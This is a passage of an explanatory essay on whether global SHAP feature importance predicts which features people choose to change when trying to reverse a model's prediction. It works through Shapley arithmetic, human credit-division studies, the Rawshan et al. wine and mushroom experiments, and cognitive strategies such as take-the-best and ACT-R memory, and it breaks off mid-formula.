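# Does Global SHAP Feature Importance Predict What People Decide About a Model?

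## What global SHAP importance measures and what predicting a choice means

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) explains a machine-learning model's output by dividing a single prediction among the model's features, which are input variables such as a wine's acidity or a loan applicant's income. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, and it has become a standard tool for models that work on tables of data. Many users rely on an averaged form. They compute the division for many cases, average the size of each feature's share, and rank the features by that average. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) interviewed ten machine-learning developers for *Summarize with Caution*, and all ten said they used such rankings somewhere in their work, for instance to check that a model relied on sensible features.

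The ranking describes a model, but people reasoning about that model may not follow the ranking when they decide which features matter. For example, someone who has to change one thing about a rejected loan application so that the model will approve it must pick a feature. In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) directly tested whether global SHAP importance predicts that pick, and it did so much better than chance.

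### From the Shapley value to a ranking

The arithmetic comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley introduced the value in 1953, as Hart (2008) recounts in the encyclopedia entry *Shapley Value*, for games in which players form coalitions and have to share what the coalition earns. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, give the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work that day. Take one employee, i, and any group S of the others. The profit with i present, minus the profit without, is what i adds to that group. The Shapley value of i is a weighted average of these additions over all possible groups:

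φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

Here n is the number of players, v(S) is the profit that group S makes, and the sum covers every group that excludes i. If the employees arrive one at a time in random order, the weight is the probability that exactly the members of S are already there when i arrives. Averaging what i adds over every possible order of arrival therefore gives the same answer. With two players, there are only two orders.

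To apply the formula to a model, we must first define what it means for a feature to be absent. Lundberg and Lee let v(S) be the model's expected prediction when only the features in S are known. When no features are known, this is the model's average output over all cases, which they call the base value, and when all features are known, it is the prediction for the case at hand. A feature's local SHAP value is its Shapley value in the game defined by v. It is positive if the feature pushed the prediction up and negative if it pushed the prediction down. The local values of all the features add up exactly to the prediction minus the base value.

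Lundberg and Lee call this adding-up property local accuracy. They proved that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of feature effects, only Shapley values combine it with two further properties: a missing feature gets zero credit, and a feature's credit does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more regardless of which other features are present. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes explicit, the division is unique only once someone has chosen v, and there is more than one reasonable choice. Chen and colleagues describe the two common ones. The conditional version fills in absent features with values that tend to accompany the known ones, while the marginal version ignores such links and draws replacement values from the whole dataset. The two versions agree when features are independent, but when two features are correlated, the conditional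 version can give credit to one that the model never uses.

Global SHAP importance is the mean absolute local SHAP value of a feature over a dataset. In symbols, for m cases and feature j,

Iⱼ = (1/m) Σ |φⱼ(x)|

where φⱼ(x) is the local value of feature j in case x and the sum runs over the m cases. This is the formula that Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) give in *φ-Table*, and the software's documentation for SHAP's *bar plot* defines global importance in the same way.

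### A lender with two conditions

Suppose a lender's model approves an application (output 1) if the applicant has sufficient income (condition A) and no past default (condition B), and otherwise rejects it (output 0). Half of all applicants meet A, nine in ten meet B, and the two conditions are independent, so the average output is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.

The model rejects an applicant with sufficient income and a past default, so the local values must account for a drop from 0.45 to 0. If the income is revealed first, the expected output rises from 0.45 to 0.9, because the model approves 90% of applicants with sufficient income, and A's contribution is +0.45. Revealing the default then lowers the expected output from 0.9 to 0, so B's contribution is −0.9. If the default is revealed first, the expected output falls from 0.45 to 0, so B's contribution is −0.45. Revealing the income then changes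 nothing, so A's contribution is 0. Averaging the two orders gives A a local value of +0.225 and B a local value of −0.675, which add up to the required −0.45.

The same steps give the values for the other three kinds of applicant.

| Applicant | Share of applicants | Output | Local value of A (income) | Local value of B (no default) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 45% | 1 | +0.475 | +0.075 |
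| A, not B | 5% | 0 | +0.225 | −0.675 |
| B, not A | 45% | 0 | −0.475 | +0.025 |
| Neither | 5% | 0 | −0.225 | −0.225 |

The global importance of A is the average of its absolute SHAP values, with each row weighted by its share: 0.45 × 0.475 + 0.05 × 0.225 + 0.45 × 0.475 + 0.05 × 0.225 = 0.45. For B, the same calculation gives 0.45 × 0.075 + 0.05 × 0.675 + 0.45 × 0.025 + 0.05 × 0.225 = 0.09.

Income therefore comes out five times as important as the credit record, although the rule treats the two conditions alike by requiring both. The gap arises because income splits the applicants in half, while hardly any of them have a default. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, describe a similar rule in which a patient gets a high risk score only with both fever and cough, but there the two symptoms are equally common. A patient with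 both symptoms scores 80, against an average of 20, and SHAP splits the 60-point difference evenly between them. Global importance thus depends on the population as well as the model, and the same lender would have a different ranking in a town where defaults were common.

### What the average discards

The first thing lost in a global importance is the sign of the local values. The sign is dropped because positive and negative values can cancel. In the lender's case, the signed values of each feature average to exactly zero, which would make both features look irrelevant. But without the sign, a global importance of 0.45 for income does not show whether more income helps or hurts. Readers infer the direction from common sense, though some features have no single direction. Kim and colleagues prove this with a feature that enters a model only as its square. Large positive and large negative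 values change the output in the same way, so the feature can have an arbitrarily large global importance while the best straight-line summary of its effect has a slope of zero.

Averaging also hides how features rank in individual cases. For the applicant with sufficient income and a past default, the default outweighs the income by three to one, the reverse of the global order. Okeson and colleagues found a milder version of this in a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Capital gain ranked third by mean absolute value, with a score of 0.73, but it was among the three most influential features for only 20% of the people in the data. Weekly working hours scored 0.43 but reached the top three for 34%. This can happen because very large SHAP values for a few people can raise a feature's average above that of a feature with moderate values for many.

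How much information averaging loses depends on what the scores are used for. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared local and averaged SHAP values for components inside a neural network, checking both against the components' measured effects. Local values initially appeared far better at capturing both the size and the direction of the effects. When the comparison included only components active in the given example, local values were no longer better at ranking effects by size, though they were still better at capturing direction. In that setting, much of what local values added about size was information about which components were active.

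Interactions are harder to see, because even the local values mix them with the features' separate effects. Lundberg and colleagues devised SHAP interaction values to separate them. For the applicant with income and a default, the separate effects are +0.45 for A and −0.45 for B, and a joint effect of −0.45 remains because income doesn't help an applicant who has defaulted. Ordinary local values assign half of the joint effect to each feature, and the global scores, which average those values, don't show it. A second lender that computes a credit score of 0.9 points for sufficient income plus 0.5 points for no default has no interaction. The local value of income is always +0.45 or −0.45, and that of the credit record is +0.05 for nine applicants in ten and −0.45 for the tenth. The global importances are 0.45 and 0.09, the same as for the first lender. Yet a good income can make up for a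 default only under the second lender's scheme, a difference that anyone applying for a loan would want to know about.

### Two ways to ask people about a model

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed two tasks of this kind in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. In forward simulation, a person sees a case, usually with some explanation of the model, and predicts the model's output. For the applicant with sufficient income and a past default, the right answer is "reject", even if the person thinks the applicant deserves the loan, because the task is to predict what the model does. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees the case and the output and says what change to the case would change the output. For this applicant, the answer is to remove the default, but no single change would work for an applicant who fails both conditions.

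Researchers have measured understanding by forward simulation far more often than by counterfactual simulation. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a survey of experiments on how people make decisions with AI, lists thirteen studies that used the first and two that used the second.

The term "counterfactual simulation" also covers two different tasks. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) wrote the edits themselves and had people predict the output for each edited case, which they considered easier to run at scale than asking people for creative edits. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the term the same way. The difference matters here because a person who only predicts an output never picks a feature. Below, counterfactual simulation means the original task, in which the person makes the change.

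Rawshan and colleagues ran both tasks with 340 online participants. The models were neural networks that used six features to classify wines by quality or mushrooms by whether they were edible. The classes were labeled only "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that prior knowledge would help less. Each participant made 40 forward predictions and then completed 40 counterfactual trials. In each counterfactual trial, the participant chose one feature and moved a slider to change its value, such as a wine's alcohol content, to try to get the model to put the item in the other class.

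A counterfactual answer of this sort consists of a feature and the size of the change to it. Global SHAP importance is relevant only to the feature. It has no sign, so it cannot show which way the slider should go or provide a forward prediction.

### Turning importance into a prediction about people

Rawshan and colleagues divided each feature's global SHAP importance by the total over all six features and used the result as the predicted probability that a person would pick that feature. For the lender, the total is 0.54, so income's share is 0.45/0.54, or five sixths, and the credit record's share is one sixth. This method predicts that five in six people will change the income, whoever the applicant is.

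This prediction is poor for the applicant with sufficient income and a default, at least about anyone who has grasped the rule, because changing the income achieves nothing. It does much better across all rejected applicants. Of every 55, 45 lack only the income, five lack only the clean record, and five lack both. When most cases are alike, a predictor that makes the same prediction for every case can still be right most of the time.

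Converting scores to shares requires an assumption about people that SHAP does not supply. One could equally assume that everyone always picks the top feature. Other global scores could also be used in the calculation. *Regional Explanations* (2026) describes an older measure from sensitivity analysis that applies Shapley's formula to the variance of the output and gives results that can be read directly as percentages. For the lender, it assigns 86% to income and 14% to the credit record, close to the 83% and 17% from global SHAP importance, but the two measures may differ more for other models.

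The negative log-likelihood, or NLL, measures how well predicted probabilities match people's actual choices. It is the sum, over all choices, of the natural logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the option the person chose, with the sign reversed. Lower is better. A predictor that gave probability 1 to every option people chose would score 0, while giving a very small probability to an option someone chose adds a lot to the score.

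The natural comparison is a random baseline, which gives every option the same probability. With six features, each choice has probability 1/6 and adds ln 6, about 1.79, to the score, so 40 choices score 40 ln 6 = 71.67. A prediction can score worse (higher) than the baseline. Suppose ten people each edit the application with sufficient income and a default, and eight of them change the default. With two options, the random baseline scores 10 ln 2 = 6.93. The lender's global SHAP shares score 14.70, because they give changing the default a probability of only 1/6. If eight of the ten had changed the income instead, the same shares would have scored 5.04, which is better than the baseline.

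NLL favours flexible predictors, because a predictor that researchers can adjust to each person's answers will fit those answers better for that reason alone. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) penalizes this flexibility. It is twice the NLL plus ln n for every parameter fitted to the choices, where n is the number of choices. With 40 choices, each parameter adds 3.69. The random baseline and the global SHAP predictor have no fitted parameters, so the BIC of each is twice its NLL, which is 143.34 for the random baseline.

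BIC's penalty for fitted parameters can reverse a comparison, and it did so once in the forward task that Rawshan and colleagues ran. Among participants who saw a decision tree for the mushrooms, the researchers' cognitive model, a program that imitates the steps and limits of human reasoning, had a better NLL (20.7) than a simpler predictor that mostly repeated the tree's own answers (21.7). But the cognitive model had three parameters fitted to each person and the simpler predictor had one, so the simpler predictor had the better BIC (47.1 versus 52.5).

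### Three questions about SHAP

"SHAP predicts what people choose", "SHAP explains the model well" and "SHAP helps people understand" are separate claims that are easy to confuse, and each needs its own experiment.

*Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) distinguishes faithfulness, which is whether an explanation describes the model, from intelligibility, which is whether people can make sense of the explanation. Researchers can test the faithfulness of SHAP without human participants by altering inputs or internal components and checking whether the output changes as the SHAP values imply. The 2026 comparison of local and averaged values was a test of this kind.

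Testing whether SHAP helps people requires showing it to them and measuring whether they get better at something. Hase and Bansal did this for five other explanation methods, testing students before and after they saw the explanations. On data about people's incomes, the students predicted the model's output correctly about 71% of the time before seeing any explanations. LIME, a relative of SHAP that fits a simple linear model around a single case, raised their accuracy by about 11 percentage points, and none of the other four methods had a clear effect on that dataset. In simulation tasks like this one, where people predict a model's output, a person who relies on an explanation will tend to fail if it is unfaithful to the model or unreadable. *A constraints-based approach to fully interpretable neural networks for detecting learner behaviors* (2025) counts this as a merit of the tasks,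 since one experiment then bears on both faithfulness and helpfulness. However, a poor score does not show whether the explanation was unfaithful or unreadable.

The remaining question is whether global SHAP importance predicts what people choose, and answering it doesn't require showing anyone a SHAP value. The participants in the study by Rawshan and colleagues saw linear weights, a decision tree or a mixture of the two. The researchers calculated SHAP importance from the underlying neural network and used it only to forecast participants' choices. Such a forecast can fail even when SHAP is faithful to the model, as it does for the applicant with the default, whose local values are exactly correct. It can also succeed for reasons that have little to do with SHAP. For instance, people may keep changing the wine's alcohol content out of habit, and alcohol may happen to be a feature the model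 relies on.

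## The case that global SHAP importance predicts choices

People learn how a model behaves, which is a better reason than habit to expect the forecast to succeed. Someone who has watched a model classify dozens of wines may have noticed that its answers change with alcohol content and hardly at all with pH. If they then have to reverse one of the answers, alcohol is the natural thing to change. Global SHAP importance measures how much each feature moves the model's output, so it should give high scores to the features that person would pick.

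Global SHAP importance can predict people's choices only if they learn which features matter and use that knowledge when they choose. Research on human judgment supports the first condition up to a point. In a lens-model study, people estimate something uncertain from several cues, and researchers compare the estimates with the true values. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, analyzed many such studies together and found fairly high accuracy on average. The most effective feedback was information about the task itself, which is the type of information a model explanation provides. But people can judge well without knowing which cues matter most. Rawshan and colleagues point to older research in which simply weighting every cue equally also performed strongly.

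In *CoAX*, a companion study, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 students to think aloud while they predicted a model's output from five features. Those who saw no explanation tried to work out which features affected the output in general and ignored the rest. One student decided from an earlier wine example that "pH is not that important". In the paper's larger online experiment, people who had practiced with explanations that scored each feature generally predicted better than people who had never seen explanations, even on trials without them.

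In the interviews before the direct test, one student who had learned that a mushroom's width was "a big positive factor" planned to use that knowledge to flip the prediction, by changing the width repeatedly until it did.

### Early evidence from dividing credit

Lundberg and Lee, who developed SHAP, compared it with human intuition from the start. They assumed that good explanations should be "consistent with explanations from humans who understand that model", and they gave two small problems to people recruited online. In one, 30 people divided a sickness score of 2 between fever and cough, under a rule that gave 5 points for either symptom alone and 2 for both. In the other, 52 people divided $5 among three men who had answered five, four and no questions correctly. The men had won the money together, at a dollar for each correct answer by the best of them. The Shapley value gives them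 $3, $2 and $0. Either of the first two could have won $4 alone, so they split that amount, and the first man gets the extra dollar. People's answers agreed much better with SHAP than with the rival methods.

In 2018, Lundberg and colleagues used a simpler problem, a rule that gives a high risk score only to patients with both fever and cough. They showed 34 people its decision tree and asked them to divide the 60-point increase for such a patient, from the average of 20 to 80, between the symptoms as they thought best. Participants needed no expertise in machine learning and could enter any numbers. The most common answer was 30 points each, which matches SHAP's answer. A smaller group gave more to fever, which the tree tests first. Even fewer gave more to cough, as does an older method that follows the tree from the top. That method gives fever 20 points because learning of it raises the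 expected risk from 20 to 40, and gives cough 40 points because learning of it then raises the risk from 40 to 80.

The 2018 result suggests that many people find SHAP's treatment of a joint effect natural. It cannot show that they reason roughly as Shapley did, because simply halving 60 also gives 30 and 30. It is even weaker evidence about choices. The participants divided credit for a single patient, so their answers correspond to local SHAP values, and the two features were equally important, so there was no ranking to follow. Participants could also see the whole model and did not have to learn how it worked.

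A follow-up in *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) used more cases but left much the same ambiguity. Thirty-three people divided sickness scores among fever, cough and headache for three patients under each of four rules. Methods based on Shapley values matched the human consensus in all twelve cases. Under every rule, however, fever and cough had equal effects and headache had none. The researchers calculated SHAP values by comparison with a healthy population. If healthy people have no symptoms, you can get all twelve SHAP answers by ignoring the headache and splitting the score equally between whichever of the other two symptoms the patient has. But every patient had a headache and the consensus gave it no credit, so people could at least recognize a feature that the model didn't use.

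Testing whether people favor the Shapley value over an equal split requires games in which the two differ. d'Eon and Larson (2020) ran two such experiments, with 75 and 74 people, in *Testing Axioms Against Human Reward Divisions in Cooperative Games*. Participants saw what every combination of three fictional players could earn, then divided 60 pieces of gold among the three. In one game, A and B could each earn 10 alone and C could earn nothing, but C added 30 by joining A, while B added 20. The Shapley value gives 30 to A and 15 each to B and C. In games of this kind, most people's answers lay between an equal split and a division of 30, 30 and 0, which rewards the players for what they could earn alone. In four of the six games with these Shapley values, no participant chose the Shapley division.

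de Clippel and Rozen (2022), in *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, found a closer match. A mixture of the equal split and the Shapley value, with a single parameter for the proportions, described their participants' divisions well. But as d'Eon and Larson point out, nobody in those games could earn anything alone, so participants had no solo earnings to be drawn to. The early problem with the $5 prize doesn't settle the matter either. Dividing the money in proportion to what each man would have won alone gives $2.78, $2.22 and nothing, which rounds to the Shapley division.

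These experiments with gold may exaggerate the gap between people's intuitions and SHAP. Participants gave something even to players who contributed nothing, perhaps out of a sense of fairness that people don't apply to model features such as a headache. The experiments are still a reason to doubt that intuition follows the Shapley value when features matter mainly in combination.

Some evidence also comes from realistic cases. In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (2019), people assigned contributions to the features of individual alerts, and the researchers correlated these with the SHAP values. For most alerts, the model's prediction was correct and the correlation was above 0.20. The researchers called this strong agreement, though a correlation of 0.20 is usually considered weak. A person and a correct model may also agree about a case because both reflect how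 the world works, even if the person has learned nothing about the model.

### The direct test

All these studies asked people to assign credit. In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan and colleagues instead observed which feature people changed when they wanted a different output, which is much closer to the choices being forecast.

The models were neural networks that classified 85.0% of wines and 78.2% of mushrooms correctly on data held back from training. Each participant worked on either wines or mushrooms and saw a simpler model that imitated the network. The researchers selected cases so that the two models agreed 90% of the time. Some participants saw the simpler model as a table of linear weights, in which each feature's value is multiplied by a fixed factor and the sign of the total gives the answer. Others saw it as rules in a decision tree two or three levels deep. For the rest, the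 computer picked weights or rules at random on each trial that included an explanation.

Participants first completed 40 forward trials and were told the network's prediction after each one. The researchers report group accuracies of 64% to 79%, where guessing would give 50%, so participants had learned something about the networks. In the counterfactual trials that followed, half of which showed the explanation, participants chose a feature and had to change it by just enough to reverse the network's prediction. They were not told whether a change had worked, so they had to base their choices on what they had already learned or could read off the explanation.

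The researchers used each feature's share of the total global SHAP importance, calculated over the network's training data, as their forecast of these choices. The forecast didn't depend on the participants' answers, so the researchers could have made it before recruiting anyone.

The table shows how well global SHAP importance predicted people's choices. The random baseline scores 71.67 in every group, which corresponds to a probability of 0.17 for each choice.

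| Data | Explanation | NLL of global SHAP | Average probability given to the chosen feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | Rules | 42.1 | 0.35 |
| Wine | Weights | 56.3 | 0.24 |
| Wine | Mix | 54.7 | 0.25 |
| Mushrooms | Rules | 50.2 | 0.29 |
| Mushrooms | Weights | 55.1 | 0.25 |
| Mushrooms | Mix | 51.0 | 0.28 |

The last column comes from dividing the NLL by the 40 choices and undoing the logarithm. For wine with rules, this gives e^(−42.1/40) = 0.35. The result is a geometric average, which a few very low probabilities pull down more than they would an ordinary average. (The published BIC for the mix on wine implies an NLL of 53.2, but this would raise the probability only to 0.26.)

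Global SHAP importance predicted choices clearly better than chance in all six groups. Even in its worst group, weights on wine, it gave an average participant's 40 choices a joint probability several million times as high as guessing did. That number overstates the evidence because it treats each choice as independent, and a person who changes the same feature 40 times may have made only one decision. The six groups' results aren't independent either, since the three wine groups share one SHAP ranking and the three mushroom groups share another. Still, the SHAP forecast used no data about people, so it could easily have done worse than chance. CoXAM, the researchers' own cognitive model, predicted the choices even better, but with three parameters fitted to each participant.

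### Whether knowledge of the model explains the success

If people pick important features because they have learned the model, global SHAP importance should best predict the choices of the people who understand it best. The mushroom results fit this. When they could see the explanation, participants given rules predicted the network's output more accurately than participants given weights (78.7% against 65.6%), and SHAP also better predicted their choices.

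The wine results do not fit. Participants with weights were more accurate than those with rules when they worked without the explanation (72.3% against 63.9%), and they reversed the network's answer in more of the counterfactual trials (43.6% against 26.8%). Yet SHAP gave their choices an average probability of only 0.24, against 0.35 for the rules group. The network and the forecast were the same for both groups, so the difference must lie in which features people picked.

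One answer is that participants had to change a feature by enough, as well as choose a good one. Those with rules made smaller changes, probably because they were recalling the tree's exact thresholds, and a small change to an important feature may not change the output. They could therefore have failed even if they knew which features mattered.

The tree may also have narrowed their choices. A small tree tests only a few features, and these are likely to be important because tree-building procedures look for informative splits. Participants could have chosen the same feature on trial after trial, which global SHAP would predict more easily because its forecast is the same for every wine. The better-informed participants with weights may have adapted their choices to each wine. If so, part of SHAP's success comes from people who used its top-ranked features without thinking much about the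 wine they were judging.

### What the tutorial taught

The tutorial for participants who saw weights suggested that, as a possible shortcut, they focus on features whose contributions to the total are usually large. Its wine example named vinegar taint, alcohol and sulphates. On both datasets, SHAP predicted these participants' choices worst, which is the opposite of what we would expect if it worked only because people followed the hint.

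The hint may in fact have led people away from SHAP's ranking. In the participants' table, a feature's contribution was its factor multiplied by its value. Lundberg and Lee show that in a linear model with independent features, the SHAP value is instead the factor multiplied by the difference between the value and its average:

φⱼ = wⱼ (xⱼ − E[xⱼ])

Here wⱼ is the factor, xⱼ is the feature's value in this case, and E[xⱼ] is its average over all cases. So a feature that hardly varies can contribute a lot to every total and still have a low global SHAP importance.

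The wines in the tutorial had a pH between 3.12 and 3.51 and an alcohol content between 9.3% and 12%. Suppose the factors were 12 for pH and 3 for alcohol. Then pH would contribute 37 to 42 points, and alcohol 28 to 36. Anyone who followed the hint would look at pH first. But differences in pH could change the total by less than 5 points, while differences in alcohol could change it by 8, so SHAP would normally rank alcohol higher. People who looked only at the factors could make the same mistake, because the size of a factor depends on the feature's units.

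The factors in this example are invented, and the researchers did not test whether such confusion explains the weaker fit. But the example shows that people can study a correct explanation, focus on what it presents as large, and still rank the features differently from SHAP. The argument from learning assumes that knowing a model leads to one ranking of its features, but when the explanation shows weights, what people learn may depend on which column of the table they look at.

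### Who made the choices, and on which task

The participants never saw a SHAP value, which makes the study a better test of whether SHAP importance predicts choices. If the researchers had displayed the ranking and people had then picked the top feature, the result would show only that people could follow the ranking they were given.

The researchers tested global SHAP importance only on the counterfactual trials, since a ranking without signs cannot predict a forward answer. This limits the finding, because someone may change the alcohol content when asked to reverse an output but weigh the features quite differently when asked to predict one. Prediction is the more common task in studies of this kind.

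The counterfactual trials also always came second. Rawshan and colleagues chose this order so that participants would understand the model before trying to change its output, and they acknowledge that it may have affected the results. All the evidence therefore comes from people who had just made 40 predictions with feedback. If learning makes people's choices follow importance, SHAP should predict newcomers' choices less well, and its predictions should improve as they practice. An experiment that varied the amount of practice would test this argument more directly than another comparison with chance.

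The participants were also a select group. The researchers excluded 300 people who failed questions about the interface and the explanations, such as whether a feature's factor changes from case to case, which left 53% of those screened. In the CoAX experiment, Rawshan and colleagues kept 335 of 500 people, or 67%, and they cite rates of 71% and 76% from earlier work. Strict screening is reasonable when the claim is about people who have learned a model. The results are less reliable for a company that wants to forecast what its customers will do, since many of them might have failed the same questions.

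The effect of including the excluded participants would depend on how they choose. If they pick features at random, the random baseline would still score 71.67 for them, but global SHAP importance would on average score worse, because any unequal set of probabilities loses more on the features it underrates than it gains on the ones it favors. Enough such participants would erase SHAP's advantage. Screening does not remove everyone who answers at random. In the CoAX experiment, random answering best described 14.2% of the participants who had passed. If the wine and mushroom groups contained a similar share, the scores in the table understate how well global SHAP importance predicts people who are trying.

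## The case that people follow reasoning strategies instead

People may choose by following reasoning strategies, short procedures that depend on what they remember, how much effort they want to spend and what they see on the screen. Even people who are trying may not work out which features matter most. When they have to reverse the model's answer for a wine, they may just move the same slider as last time. Global SHAP importance would then predict a choice only when the person's strategy happens to lead to an important feature.

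The direct test's wine results fit this view. SHAP predicted choices better for people who had seen a decision tree than for those who had seen weights, so the form of the explanation evidently affected which features people picked.

### Judging well without a ranking

Psychologists studied such procedures long before SHAP existed. In *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) described how someone might decide which of two German cities has more inhabitants, using nine yes-or-no cues such as whether a city has a team in the top soccer league. In the procedure they call take-the-best, a person who has heard of only one of the cities chooses that one. Someone who knows both starts with the most valid cue, the one that most often points to the larger city when it tells two cities apart. If only one of the cities is known to have it, the person chooses that city and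 stops, even if all the less valid cues favor the other city. Otherwise they go on to the next most valid cue.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein simulated people with different amounts of knowledge about Germany's 83 largest cities. Take-the-best picked the right city 65.8% of the time on average, compared with 65.7% for multiple regression, a statistical method that weighs all the cues together. Take-the-best used an average of only 5.9 of the 20 available facts about each pair.

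The order of cues in take-the-best can differ greatly from a SHAP ranking. Being the national capital comes first because the capital is always the larger city in a pair. But only one city is the capital, so this cue separates just 2% of pairs, whereas having a university separates 51%. If a proportion p of cities have a cue, it separates about 2p(1 − p) of pairs. The same quantity appears in global SHAP importance. In a linear model with independent features, a yes-or-no feature with weight w has a local value of w(1 − p) when it is present and −wp when it is absent, so its global importance is

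I = p × |w|(1 − p) + (1 − p) × |w|p = |w| × 2p(1 − p)

Global SHAP importance combines how much a feature counts with how often it differs between cases. For the lender that adds up a credit score, this gives 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for income and 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09 for the credit record, as before. Take-the-best ranks cues by reliability alone, and the cue that determines the choice changes from pair to pair. Someone could therefore use sound knowledge in a sensible order and still not choose in proportion to SHAP importance.

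However, these simulations do not show that people use take-the-best. Gigerenzer and Goldstein cite earlier experiments in its favor, but in the simulations they assumed that people use it and tested how accurate it would make them.

Dawes (1979) showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that people can also predict well without the right weights. In one of the studies he reviews, graduate students predicted other students' grades from ten measures, such as test scores and peer ratings. Their predictions correlated with the real grades at 0.33 on average. Putting the ten measures on a common scale and adding them up gave a correlation of 0.60. Weights that researchers had optimized on other students gave 0.57, and random weights with the right signs averaged 0.51.

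Equal weights do well because different weighted sums of the same cues tend to give similar results. For two uncorrelated cues X and Y on the same scale, the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80, even though they give the larger weight to different cues. A plain sum can work even when cues matter only in combination. In another study in Dawes's review, people estimated the values of ellipses from their size, shape and shade, and learned the right answer after each estimate. The true values came from multiplying these properties in pairs and adding the products. A plain sum of the three properties had a correlation of 0.97 with the true values, compared with 0.84 for people's estimates.

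This weakens the argument that people who learn a model also learn its ranking. Someone who knows only which way each feature pushes may predict the model well enough that feedback gives them little reason to refine the weights. But participants in the direct test can't all have treated the six features as equal. People who did so would choose as the random baseline predicts, and SHAP predicted choices better than that baseline in every group. Dawes also thought that people are good at selecting the right cues and bad at combining them. In the counterfactual task, participants only have to select one feature, which may be the part they are good at.

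### Four ways to reverse a prediction

Before building CoXAM, their cognitive model, Rawshan and colleagues asked 24 students to think aloud while working with weights and decision trees. They then programmed four strategies for the counterfactual task based on what the students said.

**Inverse calculation** requires the table of weights to be on the screen. To reverse the answer, a person has to bring the table's total across zero. CoXAM picks a feature with a probability proportional to the size of its factor:

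P(j) = |wⱼ| / Σ |wᵣ|

Here wⱼ is the factor of feature j, and the sum runs over all features. The model then divides the total by the chosen factor to find how far to move the slider, and adds a small margin. One student, with a total of 290 and a factor of 90 for a mushroom's height, used this method to calculate that the height had to fall by "3 point something".

The formula resembles the SHAP forecast, which also turns scores into shares, but it uses factors instead of importances. In the invented wine table with a factor of 12 for pH and 3 for alcohol, inverse calculation would pick pH four times as often as alcohol, although SHAP would normally rank alcohol higher. Choosing pH could also fail, because bringing a total of 6 down to zero would require pH to fall by 0.5, which is more than its whole range among the wines in the tutorial. Alcohol would have to fall by 2 percentage points,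 which is within its range of 2.7 points.

**Inverse feature attribution** follows the same steps with rough impressions in place of the factors. The student who planned to keep changing the mushroom's width was reasoning this way. In CoXAM, each impression is a range of plausible weights with a mean μⱼ. The mean starts at +1 or −1, depending on the sign of the factor, so the simulated person begins with equal weights like those that Dawes studied. Each forward trial then updates the impressions:

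μⱼ′ = μⱼ + sⱼ × xⱼ × (y − p)

Here y is the network's answer, coded as 1 or 0, p is the probability predicted beforehand, xⱼ is the feature's value, and sⱼ is the remaining uncertainty about its weight. The mean changes most after surprising answers, and the changes become smaller as the person gains experience. If people learn like this, their choices should come to favor features that affect the network. This strategy could therefore explain some of SHAP's success, and to that extent the two positions agree.

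**Threshold crossing** applies to decision trees. One student followed a tree for a wine with 13% alcohol. The alcohol was above the first threshold of 11, the vinegar taint was below 0.56, and the sulphates, at 0.77, were above 0.5, so the tree classified the wine as Type 2. To reverse such an answer, some students changed the feature at the top of the tree, which is easy to remember. In this example, that means lowering the alcohol below 11. Others changed the last feature on the path, here by lowering the sulphates below 0.5, which usually leads straight to the opposite answer. CoXAM also allows for changes at any depth in between, and gives the highest probability to nodes near a preferred depth.

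The feature at the top of a tree is likely to be important, so people who start there will tend to make the choices SHAP predicts. People who start at the bottom may not, even if they know the tree equally well.

**Repeating an earlier change** takes the least effort. One student made "the same change of Sulphates as last time". CoXAM stores its earlier changes, retrieves one that aimed at the same answer, and applies it again. Gigerenzer and Goldstein simulated a related shortcut called Take The Last for the city question. It starts with the cue that settled the previous question, and it was right 64.5% of the time, nearly as often as take-the-best. But Take The Last moves to another cue if the first doesn't separate the two cities, and participants in the counterfactual task got no such signal to try something else.

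### Memory and the cost of time

A person can use a factor or a threshold from memory only if they can recall it. CoXAM gives each stored item an activation, following a well-known theory of memory called ACT-R:

A = ln( Σ Δtⱼ^(−0.5) ) − m + noise

The sum covers every past use of the item, Δtⱼ is the time since use j, and m is the number of details in which the item differs from what the person is trying to recall. The simulated person recalls the item with the highest activation if that activation is above a threshold, which the researchers fitted to each participant. Suppose we measure time in seconds and the threshold is −1. Leaving noise aside, an item used 4 and 16 seconds ago has an activation of ln(0.5 + 0.25) = −0.29, so the person recalls it. An item used once, 100 seconds ago, has an activation of ln 0.1 = −2.30, which is too low for the person to recall it.

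Trees are harder to remember than weights in CoXAM, which stores each node's feature, threshold and next node as separate items, plus the answer at the end of the path. Following a path through three nodes from memory takes ten successful recalls. If each recall independently succeeded 95% of the time, all ten would succeed only 60% of the time. Someone who forgets one factor in a table of weights can still use the rest.

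The participants' forward predictions fit this account. When the tree was not on the screen, accuracy in the rules groups fell from 74.8% to 63.9% on wine and from 78.7% to 63.9% on mushrooms, while accuracy did not drop significantly for people with weights. The evidence that memory affects which feature people choose to change is weaker. On the counterfactual trials, varying the memory threshold had only weak and inconsistent effects on CoXAM's success rate. Rawshan and colleagues suggest that participants had largely absorbed the explanation by then.

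CoXAM chooses among strategies by trading accuracy against time. The value of strategy s is

V(s) = U(s) − γ × T(s)

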